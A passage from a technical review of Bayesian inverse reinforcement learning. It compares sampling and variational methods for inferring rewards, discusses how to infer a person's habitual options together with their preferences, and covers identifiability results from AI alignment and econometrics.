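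To evaluate a proposal, ValueWalk computes the likelihood of the observed actions from the Q-values and the prior probability from the rewards. It multiplies these by a determinant that corrects for how converting Q-values into rewards stretches or compresses the space. Leaving out the determinant made little difference in practice. To compute the gradient, ValueWalk replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation.

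Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk (Ramachandran and Amir's random walk over rewards) and with a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC. The table shows how many seconds each method took to produce one effective sample, which is as much information as one independent draw provides.

| Method | 9-cell grid | 36-cell grid | 144-cell grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
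| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and switching to Q-values gave a further 24-fold gain. A thousand effective samples would take almost three days with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. On the smallest grid, where a random walk already works well, HMC barely helped. The rewards that ValueWalk and PolicyWalk sampled there did not differ significantly, as expected of two methods that target the same posterior.

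The samples also show why a full posterior is useful. In the smallest grid, the demonstrator heads for a corner that ends the episode. The corner may have a positive reward, or the demonstrator may be escaping penalties elsewhere. ValueWalk's samples include both explanations, and the corner's reward is negative only in samples where other rewards are negative too.

ValueWalk also works in continuous state spaces, using a small neural network to represent the Q-values. On three standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, it came close to the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than a variational method needed. But it took 2 to 19 hours, while the variational method took 1 to 5 minutes.

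The shortcut works best when there are as many unknown rewards as Q-values. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found ValueWalk unsuitable for a 36-cell grid with only three unknown rewards, one each for mud, water and lava. They do not say why, but a likely reason is that all mud cells must have the same reward in the model, and almost any change to the Q-values implies different rewards for two of them.

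Cundy and Filan's taxi grid has the same problem. Its 500 states and six actions give 3,000 Q-values, but the observer is uncertain only about the penalties for entering 25 cells. Each penalty is also either 0 or −1, so there is no gradient even with respect to the reward. To use HMC, the observer would first have to let the penalties vary continuously, and would probably have to plan at every step.

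### Variational inference

In variational inference, the observer chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member $q$ closest to the posterior $p$. If the family consists of independent normal distributions, for example, the observer finds a mean and a standard deviation for each reward. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same.

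The observer cannot compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because that requires the total probability of the behaviour, $P(D)$. But minimising it is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big).$$

The first term favours rewards that explain the behaviour, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior. This quantity is at most $\log P(D)$, so researchers call it the evidence lower bound. The optimisation can use a small batch of demonstrations at a time, which makes it practical for large datasets and neural networks. However, the chosen family of distributions limits how accurate the result can be.

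### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to rewards. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, and the other gives a single Q-value. For each observed action $a$ in state $s$, followed by action $a'$ in state $s'$, the method maximises the sum of three terms:

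$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a') \,\big|\, s,a\big).$$

The first term makes the observed actions probable, and the KL term keeps the rewards close to the prior $P$. The remaining term links the two networks by requiring the reward that the Q-values imply for the observed step to be probable under $q$. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL to train one language model from another, points out that without this term the likelihood would not depend on the reward. The reward network would then learn nothing from the behaviour.

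AVRIL avoids repeated planning, but it learns the reward and the Q-values at the same time, so each network has to adjust as the other changes. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which keeps the reward fixed while it learns Q-values.

AVRIL's main weakness is that it learns only one value for each $Q(s,a)$. A complete set of exact Q-values determines the rewards exactly, so tying the rewards to a single set removes most of the uncertainty about them. On a nine-cell grid, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that AVRIL's standard deviation for the reward was below 0.2 in five cells where it should have been between 40 and 64.

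The results also depended heavily on $\lambda$, the strength of the link. Those figures are for $\lambda = 0.2$. At 0.5, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine cells, and at 0.1 the distribution was essentially the prior. An observer with a real demonstrator would not know the correct posterior, so could not use it to tune $\lambda$.

The published version of AVRIL also learns only about states that appear in the demonstrations, so it cannot infer that a demonstrator who always avoids a cell dislikes it. Bajgar and colleagues fixed this by adding knowledge of how actions affect the world, and used the improved version in their nine-cell test.

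### A distribution over Q-values

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues published QVIRL, a variational method that keeps the uncertainty about Q-values by using a joint normal distribution over them. It derives the rewards with the same equation as ValueWalk. A neural network gives each Q-value's mean and standard deviation, along with a description from which the method calculates the correlations between Q-values.

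The correlations matter because choices reveal the difference between two Q-values, not their overall level. Suppose the Q-values of two turns each have a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.98. Their difference then has a standard deviation of only 1, so the observer may know which turn is better while being very unsure how good either is.

The method needs two main approximations. The equation for the reward contains the maximum of several Q-values, and the maximum of normal variables is not normal. QVIRL therefore takes the maximum of two at a time and replaces each result with a normal distribution, using formulas for the mean and variance that Charles Clark published in 1961. The second approximation is a formula for averaging the Boltzmann rule over the uncertain Q-values. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 2 between two Q-values, an observer who is certain of the difference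 expects the agent to choose the better action 88% of the time. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3, this falls to about 74%.

QVIRL takes the logarithm after this averaging instead of before it, so its objective differs slightly from the evidence lower bound. The distribution that optimises it may therefore differ from the posterior, even if the chosen family contains the posterior. For example, suppose two rewards start out equally likely, and one makes an observed action ten times as probable as the other does. Bayes' theorem gives that reward a probability of 91%, but optimising the altered objective would give it 76%.

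Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's accuracy on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five short demonstrations in each. They used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as a reference. The policy score in the last row is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the best possible behaviour.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
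| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Score of a policy based on the average reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |

QVIRL's intervals were about as wide as they should be, so the altered objective did no visible harm here. AVRIL was overconfident even though the researchers had chosen its $\lambda$ to match ValueWalk on ten other grids. QVIRL did less well at predicting actions. On average, 21% of the probability in its predictions would have to move between actions to match ValueWalk's, compared with 25% for AVRIL. QVIRL was also less reliable than ValueWalk about unlikely but bad outcomes. When each method was used to choose a policy that does well in the worst 10% of cases, QVIRL's policy scored 50 in those cases and ValueWalk's 62.

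The conditions were again favourable, because the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann rule and the observer knew $\beta$. In a separate test with wrong values of $\beta$, assuming a demonstrator slightly less careful than the real one generally worked better than assuming one more careful.

QVIRL's largest tasks were two Atari video games, which it learned from raw pixels with 20 demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian reward-inference method to train from raw pixels. The scores show that it can imitate the demonstrator, but they don't show that its uncertainty about the reward is accurate, and there is no MCMC reference for tasks of this size to check it against.

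### Using uncertainty to choose demonstrations

An accurate estimate of uncertainty matters most in active learning, where the algorithm uses it to choose the situation for the next demonstration. If the algorithm underestimates the uncertainty about a road, it will not request a demonstration of how people drive there.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried AVRIL for this purpose and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, though they report this in one sentence, without figures. They used MCMC sampling instead, which took about five minutes for each new question on a grid of 100 cells.

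Bajgar and colleagues (2026) directly compared AVRIL, QVIRL and ValueWalk on random 64-cell grids, with up to 30 questions. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten questions, while QVIRL almost matched ValueWalk. In the larger spacecraft task, choosing demonstrations with QVIRL worked much better than choosing them at random.

### Why these methods do not yet reach option sets

ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL all assume that the observer knows which actions are available to the agent. Their choice rule sums over these actions, and ValueWalk and QVIRL also take a maximum over the Q-values of the actions available at the next state.

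Gradient methods can handle a second unknown besides the reward if it is continuous. Bajgar and colleagues give a version of ValueWalk that samples Q-values together with transition probabilities, though they report no experiment with it. The level of altruism in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* is another continuous unknown. But whether a driver has the routine "go to work" is a discrete unknown, so the likelihood can be computed for each case but has no gradient between them.

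Several possible ways around this, described below, draw on standard statistical techniques, but none seems to have been tested for inferring a person's options and reward together.

### Alternating between rewards and option sets

The simplest approach is to alternate between updating the reward and updating the option set. The observer first updates the reward with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), keeping the option set fixed. The observer then keeps the reward fixed, proposes adding, removing or exchanging an option, and accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis rule. Each update leaves the posterior unchanged, so the combination does too.

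In the taxi grid, the reward would consist of 25 continuous penalties. A round of 20 small HMC steps and ten proposed changes to the option set would require 30 planning runs. At ten milliseconds per run, 10,000 rounds would take 50 minutes, plus the time to compute gradients.

Gradients are harder to compute in BIHRL than in PolicyWalk with HMC, which assumes that a very small change in the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. That assumption is nearly always true. In BIHRL, even a small change in the reward alters the probabilities of the driver's later choices, and the gradient has to include this effect. The forward recursion for the likelihood adds no difficulty because it consists only of sums and products.

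Alternating does not solve the problem of unknowns that depend on each other, such as the free cells and the routine "go to work". HMC would make it easier to find good rewards for each option set, but jumping between sets would remain as difficult as before.

### Giving each option a weight

The observer could instead make the option set continuous by giving each candidate option a weight $w_o$ between 0 and 1:

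$$P(o \mid s) = \frac{w_o \exp\big(\beta Q(s,o)\big)}{\sum_{o'} w_{o'} \exp\big(\beta Q(s,o')\big)}.$$

An option with weight 0 is absent, and an option with weight 1 is fully available. The likelihood now has a gradient with respect to the weights, so HMC can update them along with the rewards.

Giving an option an intermediate weight differs from being uncertain whether it is available. In the earlier taxi example, one ride gave odds of 15.4 to 1 in favour of "taxi-lover" if the person had considered cycling and 1.02 to 1 if not. An observer who thought these two cases equally likely arrived at 1.68 to 1, whereas giving the bicycle a weight of one half produces odds of 9.3 to 1.

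The results differ because a weight of one half describes someone who always considers the bicycle but is somewhat less inclined to take it. A neutral person of this kind would still cycle 91% of the time, so the taxi ride remains surprising. Such a weight might reasonably model someone who knows a routine but seldom thinks of it. To infer whether the person has the option at all, the observer needs a prior that pushes the weights towards 0 and 1. The posterior then has separate peaks, and HMC has trouble crossing between them.

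### Using gradients to choose which option to change

Some samplers for discrete variables use a gradient only to decide which change to propose. Let $z_o$ be 1 if option $o$ is in the set and 0 if not. The observer temporarily treats $z_o$ as a continuous weight and uses the slope at the current set to estimate how much a full change would raise or lower the log-posterior:

$$d_o = (1 - 2z_o)\, \frac{\partial \log f}{\partial z_o}.$$

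The sampler then proposes changing option $o$ with probability proportional to $\exp(d_o/2)$. The Metropolis–Hastings rule uses the exact posterior to accept or reject the change, so errors in the estimate $d_o$ affect how quickly the sampler converges but not the distribution it converges to.

Using one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of every possible addition or removal could save a great deal of computation in Wikispeedia, where the candidate routines lead to 4,604 articles. Testing each change directly would require a separate planning run.

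The estimates could be poor, though. For a neutral person who took a taxi, adding the bicycle lowers the log-likelihood by 3.0. The slope when the bicycle is absent predicts a fall of 19.7, so the sampler would hardly ever propose adding it. The slope when it is present predicts that removing it would raise the log-likelihood by only 0.95. These errors arise because the first small amount of an attractive alternative changes the choice probabilities far more than the last small amount does. Attractive alternatives also distort inferred rewards the most.

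### A probability for each option

Variational inference could describe uncertainty about the option set by giving each option its own probability of being included. For Wikispeedia, this would require 4,604 probabilities instead of one for each of the $2^{4604}$ possible sets. The observer would sample sets using these probabilities, check how well each set explains the behaviour, and adjust the probabilities accordingly.

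If the options are independent, this approach cannot represent the belief that the driver has one of two routines but not both. Suppose the posterior gives these probabilities for "go to B" and "go to work":

| Routines | Posterior | Independent, 50% each | Best independent fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "go to B" | 49.9% | 25% | 99.6% |
| Only "go to work" | 49.9% | 25% | 0.0004% |
| Both | 0.1% | 25% | 0.2% |
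| Neither | 0.1% | 25% | 0.2% |

Each routine has a 50% chance of being in the set. Multiplying these chances puts half of the total probability on two sets that the posterior almost rules out. The KL divergence heavily penalises putting probability on such sets, so variational inference instead gives one routine a probability of 99.8% and the other 0.2%. Swapping the two routines gives an equally good solution, so the answer depends on where the optimisation starts.

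The false certainty carries over to the reward. If the driver has only "go to B", the probability that free cells explain the detours to the workplace might be 90%. If the driver has only "go to work", that probability might be 20%. The correct average is 55%, but the observer would report a probability close to 90% or 20%.

A richer family of distributions could fix this, for example by making the probability of one option depend on whether another is present. Using a separate parameter for every pair of Wikispeedia articles would require 10.6 million parameters. A mixture of several independent distributions would need far fewer, but it could represent only as many competing explanations as it has components.

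### Recovering rewards when options take several steps

ValueWalk's way of avoiding planning also needs to change. If the driver chooses among options, the same rearrangement gives

$$r(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \sum_{s'} p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ and choosing again. This gives the total reward while the option runs, not the reward for each step. The totals for different options also have to agree with one another, because many options include the same steps.

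In the four-cell corridor, for instance, "right" and "go to end" produce the same move from the third cell, so they must have the same Q-value there. A sampler that proposed the two Q-values separately would almost never make them equal. With 16 routines that the driver can start anywhere, the taxi grid has 11,000 Q-values but only 3,000 rewards for single actions, so most combinations of Q-values would not correspond to any reward function.

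The observer could reduce the mismatch by sampling one value for each state, as Bajgar and colleagues suggest for ordinary actions when the reward depends only on the state. There would then be as many values as rewards. But with options, the value of a state depends on how often the driver chooses each option, and those frequencies depend on the unknown rewards along the way. The observer would have to solve a set of equations instead of doing one subtraction per action. This might still be faster than planning, but there are no results showing whether it is.

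### Learning options from demonstrations

Other research learns the options themselves. Discovery of Deep Options (Fox et al., 2017) represents each option with neural networks and fits them by a form of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden options and improving the networks. The user sets the number of options in advance. The method produces a single estimate of the options and of a rule for choosing between them, but it does not infer a reward.

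Villecroze and colleagues replaced this procedure with variational inference. During training, they used continuous relaxations to replace the discrete choice between options with a smooth mixture, much like the weights above. The number of options in their approximate posterior can also change during training. They reported better results than other methods for learning skills from recorded data, but they did not infer a reward either.

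Adversarial methods recover a reward by training an imitator against a network that learns to detect the imitation. In the non-hierarchical version, the detecting network's output can serve as the inferred reward after training. oIRL (2020) extended this approach to options. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, added a term that strengthens the connection between the choice of option and the movements that follow.

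Chen and colleagues' method also alternates between guessing the hidden options and updating the networks. Its average scores on three simulated robots were as follows.

| Task | Demonstrator | Full method | Without the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,140 | 3,502 | 1,841 |
| Walker (two legs) | 5,318 | 4,354 | 3,951 |
| AntPusher (four legs, must move a box) | 116 | 114 | 82 |

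These are averages of only three runs, but the added term helped on every task. The scores measure how well the robots moved, not whether the recovered reward was correct. The form of the reward is also a problem for separating habits from preferences. It depends on the state, the action, the current option and the previous one, so it can include a reward for choosing the option "go to work". The driver's habit would then look like something the driver enjoys, which is the mistake BIHRL is designed to avoid.

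Some more recent work removes the uncertainty about options. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) taught boats to play capture the flag. Demonstrators chose from a prepared list of options, such as "attack" and "defend", instead of steering, so the program recorded which option they were using and inferred only the reward. This design is sensible when people give demonstrations through a special interface, but it does not help an observer of everyday driving.

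| Method | What it recovers | Number of options | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of Deep Options | Options | Fixed | One estimate |
| Villecroze and colleagues | Options | Open | Approximate posterior, but no reward |
| oIRL | Options and a reward | Fixed | One estimate |
| Chen and colleagues | Options and a reward | Fixed | One estimate, with probabilities for which option was running |
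| Crowley and colleagues | A reward | Supplied by hand | One estimate |

An observer could combine these methods with BIHRL by learning a list of candidate routines from demonstrations and then sampling option sets from that list. The learned routines might include habits that no designer would think of. But they would fit the trips used to learn them, so inferring the reward from the same trips would exaggerate the evidence for habits and hide evidence about the reward. It would be safer to learn the routines from some of the driver's trips and infer the reward from the others.

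## Whether behaviour can reveal both the reward and the option set

Better samplers approximate the posterior more closely, but even the exact posterior may not determine the reward. In the example of the taxi ride with the overlooked bicycle, the posterior can be computed exactly without a sampler, so the example shows what uncertainty remains when there is no approximation error.

### Five taxi rides

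Suppose the observer sees the same passenger take a taxi on five different days. As before, the passenger is either neutral or a taxi-lover and either considers cycling or does not, and all four combinations start out equally likely. If the passenger's choice set stays the same throughout, the odds in favour of "taxi-lover" are

$$\frac{0.731^5 + 0.9997^5}{0.0474^5 + 0.982^5} = 1.32.$$

After a single ride they were 1.68, so four more taxi rides have made the observer slightly less sure that the passenger loves taxis.

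| Taxi rides seen | Odds in favour of "taxi-lover" | Probability that the passenger does not consider cycling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 to 1 | 72% |
| 5 | 1.32 to 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 1.43 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 5.9 to 1 | almost 100% |

Even a taxi-lover who considers cycling would take five taxis in a row only 21% of the time. The rides are therefore mostly evidence that the passenger is choosing between a taxi and a long walk, in which case almost anyone would take the taxi. The odds that the passenger loves taxis eventually rise, because a neutral person would walk on 1.8% of days and a taxi-lover hardly ever would. But it takes about 150 rides to reach the odds that an observer who knows the passenger considered cycling would reach after one. This also relies on the Boltzmann rule being right about very rare choices.

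The result also depends on the choice set staying fixed. If the passenger instead has a fresh 50% chance of thinking of the bicycle each morning, each ride multiplies the odds by 1.68, and five rides give odds of 13 to 1.

Suppose the passenger cycles on the sixth day. If the choice set has not changed, the passenger must have considered the bicycle on each of the first five days and rejected it. The odds in favour of "taxi-lover" then rise to about 250,000 to 1. But if a friend first mentioned the bicycle that morning, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that the passenger is neutral.

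Some explanations fit an agent's behaviour equally well however long the observer watches. A passenger might value walking and taxis as a neutral person does but detest cycling, valuing it at −20. They would cycle less than once in a million trips, so in practice they behave just like a neutral person who never thinks of the bicycle. Under the Boltzmann rule, a missing option is equivalent to one whose value is minus infinity. The difference between the two passengers matters to anyone who wants to help, because only the one who never thinks of the bicycle would be glad to hear about it.

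### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and oversights. The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ in every situation and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

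Every reward is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ under some planner, where a planner is the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour. This is true because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ fits all of them. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because $\pi$ already specifies what they do in every environment. A machine that acts on a guess about the reward therefore has no protection against a very bad outcome. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

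A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
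- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These three pairs are simple because each needs only a few more lines than the shortest program for any pair that fits. The extra lines run that program's planner on its reward, which gives $\pi$, and then build the new pair from $\pi$. An equally short edit reverses all the person's preferences. If the planner $-p$ treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative, then $-p$ with $-R$ produces the same policy as $p$ with $R$. A skilful person who wants $R$ therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and fails in every choice.

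Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument, because if wants and biases really do generate a person's behaviour, a detailed account of them could also be the shortest program for that behaviour.

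The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. If it needed ten more bits to describe than the original, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would favour the original by 1,024 to 1. But a gap that small could vanish or reverse in another programming language, and no behaviour would ever change the odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with choosing between scientific theories. A scientist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions, but two rewards that predict identical behaviour can still call for opposite kinds of help.

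People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

### Whether modest assumptions suffice for option sets

BIHRL already makes some of these assumptions. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the reversed planner, since a Boltzmann-rational person always favours better options over worse ones. It is harder to rule out a person who wants nothing, which here means a driver with no preferences and a single routine that prescribes every move of the trip. A prior spread over every possible routine makes this explanation improbable at first, but two identical trips can be enough to make it more likely than not, as in the earlier example of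 a six-move routine.

Varied trips would expose the mistake, provided that routines cannot depend on the passenger's destination. A driver with no preferences who had a separate routine for each of the four landmarks would choose at random among these and the six primitive actions, and would often take passengers to the wrong place. If a routine could depend on the destination, a single routine could produce every trip the driver makes, and the absurd explanation would still fit. Assuming a short list of routines that each lead to one place is therefore a modest restriction that lets varied trips rule out the absurd explanation.

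It does not settle more ordinary disputes, such as whether someone overlooks the bicycle or detests it. Both explanations involve a positive $\beta$, a short list of options and believable preferences. An observer could assume that nobody detests cycling that strongly, but this is a substantive claim about people, and it will be false for some.

### Several explanations for one detour

The same difficulty arises over a sequence of moves when the taxi driver passes the workplace on the way to B. The detour is a habit if the driver knows the way to work but has no routine for reaching B. Alternatively, the driver may want to visit the workplace, either on every trip, as in a subgoal model, or only once per shift, perhaps to clock in.

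The last explanation needs a reward that depends on history. Topper and colleagues represent such rewards with reward machines, which have a small number of internal states. Events such as "arrived at work" switch the machine from one state to another, and each switch can carry a reward. For the driver, the machine could start in the state "not clocked in". The first visit to work would earn 3 points and switch the machine to "clocked in", and later visits would earn nothing. The 3 points would outweigh the detour's two extra moves, so the detour would be worth making once.

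A constant reward for being at work would not work as well. If every arrival earned 3 points and later rewards counted in full, the driver could gain a point each time by going back and forth between the workplace and B, and would never deliver the passenger.

Pairing each environment state with each internal state of the machine gives an ordinary Markov decision process, so Topper and colleagues could use the standard Boltzmann likelihood. The observer has to record which events preceded each action. They tested the method on three grids with noisy simulated demonstrators. In one, an agent that got wet had to dry off with a towel before recharging, and in the other two the agent delivered coffee. Agents trained on the inferred rewards averaged 1.0, 0.68 and 2.0 points, compared with 1.0, 0.55 and 1.37 for the demonstrators. The observer knew the number of internal states and the possible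 reward values. It also assumed that the demonstrator planned with primitive actions, so the tests did not include habit as a competing explanation.

New observations could separate the three explanations of the detour. The table gives the driver's most likely route in each case.

| Next observation | Habit | Wants to visit work on every trip | Wants to visit work once per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
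| A second trip in the same shift | Same detour | Same detour | Direct route |
| A colleague has shown the driver the direct route | Direct route | Same detour | Detour on the first trip only |
| The firm has moved to a building nearby | Past the old building | Past the new building | Past the new building, on the first trip only |

A reward machine that resets after each delivery would make the same predictions as the subgoal model in every row. No data could distinguish the two, but the difference doesn't matter here because both imply that the driver wants to visit work on every trip. The important question is whether the driver wants to go there at all, and more trips of the same kind do little to answer it.

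### What repeated choices can identify

Economists have studied unobserved choice sets since at least 1977, when Charles Manski gave an early treatment. They usually ask what a very large amount of data would reveal about a population. If $m(C)$ is the share of people with choice set $C$, the share who choose alternative $y$ is

$$P(y) = \sum_C m(C)\, P(y \mid C).$$

One choice per person gives only the left-hand side, and many combinations of choice sets and preferences fit it equally well.

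Repeated choices carry more information. Someone who alternates between two cereals probably considers only those two, while someone who buys three different ones must consider at least three. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* turns this idea into a theorem. With at least three choices per person, the data determine both the share of people with each choice set and how often people with that set choose each alternative. Preferences may be related to choice sets in any way, and the researcher need not know how many choice sets there are. The theorem requires four main conditions:

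- Each person's choice set stays the same.
- A person's choices are independent of one another, given the choice set and the recorded circumstances.
- People sometimes choose every alternative that they consider.
- No choice set's pattern of choices is a weighted combination of the patterns of other sets.

When each person is observed making only three choices, the last condition allows no more choice sets than there are alternatives. Walking, taxi and bicycle form seven non-empty sets, so the researcher would have to assume that at least four never occur. Observing more choices per person relaxes this limit.

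The independence condition is the hardest to meet in the taxi example. The theorem can attribute persistent behaviour to choice sets because it assumes that tastes, within a choice set, vary independently from one occasion to the next. A lasting love of taxis violates this assumption because it links one day's choice to the next, just as a fixed choice set does. An extension of the theorem allows some further lasting differences between people. In the taxi example, this could mean treating each combination of taste and choice set as a separate group. That gives four groups but only three ways to travel, so three trips per person would not meet the last condition. Even with more trips, telling neutral people from taxi-lovers among those who never consider cycling would depend on how often they walk.

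Such results would still help to interpret an individual passenger's choice, because an estimate from many passengers could replace the guess that half of them overlook the bicycle.

### Changing attention without changing taste

Another approach uses something that affects what people consider but not what they like. Suppose a city shows randomly chosen travellers a notice about hire bicycles, and everyone who sees it considers cycling. If 40% of them still take a taxi, and the values in the taxi example are right, the share $q$ of taxi-lovers satisfies

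$$0.731q + 0.0474(1-q) = 0.40,$$

which gives $q = 0.52$. Now suppose that 80% of travellers who did not see the notice take a taxi. If taxi-lovers and neutral people are equally likely to think of cycling unprompted, about 32% of travellers must have been doing so.

The notice thus lets the observer separate what people prefer from which options they consider, which a long record of ordinary trips does not. But the notice must affect only people's attention. If it also makes cycling look fashionable, the observer will underestimate how many people preferred taxis before they saw it.

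### Bounds that assume very little

Researchers can also report every answer that fits the data and their assumptions, rather than a single answer. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls this set the sharp identification region. Adding assumptions one at a time shows how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* applies this approach, assuming only one thing about choice sets, that each person considers at least $\kappa$ of the $N$ alternatives, where $\kappa$ is known. A person who chooses the best alternative they considered therefore cannot choose any of their $\kappa - 1$ worst. If $\kappa = 1$, this rules out no alternatives.

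Suppose travellers can walk, cycle or take a taxi, and each considers at least two of these options and makes no mistakes. Neutral people like cycling best, then taxis, then walking. Taxi-lovers like taxis best, then cycling, then walking. Walking-lovers like walking best, then cycling, then taxis. If 10% of travellers walk, 20% cycle and 70% take taxis, walking-lovers must make up at least 10% of travellers, since nobody else would walk. They can make up at most 30%, since they would never take a taxi. The data put no limits on how the rest divide into neutral people and taxi-lovers, because members of either group might cycle or take a taxi, depending on which options they consider.

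The researchers used this method to study car insurance. A deductible is the amount that a household pays towards a claim before the insurer pays the rest. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and pays \$60 a year to lower its deductible from \$500 to \$250. The lower deductible saves it \$12.50 a year on average, so the household seems to dislike risk strongly. But if it never considered the \$500 deductible, its choice is not evidence of that dislike.

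Earlier studies of choices under risk had often reported risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. When the researchers allowed for unobserved choice sets, they found that low risk aversion could explain the insurance data, with at least a quarter of households practically indifferent to risk. More than three in four households had made choices that the model could not explain under the usual assumption that they had considered every deductible, so these choices provided evidence about the choice sets themselves.

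That conclusion depends on the standard theory of how people evaluate risks. Other economists have kept the full choice set and changed the theory, for example by letting people misjudge probabilities. People's choices of deductible may fit either explanation, just as the taxi rides could mean that someone overlooked the bicycle or that they detested it.

### Which results carry over to sequences of moves

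Sequential behaviour does not fully reveal the reward, even when the observer knows all the options. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that choice probabilities reveal only differences between Q-values in the same state. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so there are 3,000 rewards to infer, one for each action in each state. The six probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only five are independent, and the driver's behaviour supplies only 2,500 independent numbers.

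The missing information has a specific form. For any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

produces exactly the same behaviour as $r$. It works like a deposit that the driver receives on entering a place and repays on leaving. Routines do not remove this ambiguity. As a routine runs, the deposits along the way cancel, so every option available from the same state changes in value by the same amount.

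Economists often fill the gap by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction online, which assumed that readers get no further reward after giving up on the story. If such an assumption is false, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

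Seeing the same agent in a second environment, where actions have different consequences, can help because the deposits no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agent replans for each environment with options that the observer knows. A driver with routines may keep using an old route after a road closure, or may have no routine in an unfamiliar city. The observer would then have to infer a new option set along with the original reward.

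The economists' results on choice sets also need adapting:

- **Repeated choices:** A driver's routines probably change slowly, so whole trips from the same starting point could serve as repeated choices. Successive moves within a trip could not, because a routine may link them. The observer also sees only the moves, so option sets that make every route equally likely remain indistinguishable.
- **Changes in attention:** A navigation app can give a driver new routes without changing what the driver wants. In a single choice, adding an alternative leaves the values of the others alone. In a sequence, a new routine that starts at the station makes the station itself more valuable, so the observer has to recompute the Q-values.
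- **Bounds:** These need a ranking of alternatives that does not depend on the choice set. Complete routes have such a ranking, but there are very many of them. If there are 1,000 routes and the driver considers at least ten, the bound rules out only the driver's nine worst.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

An observer may be able to put an upper limit on how much reward a person's habits lose them without knowing what the habits are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

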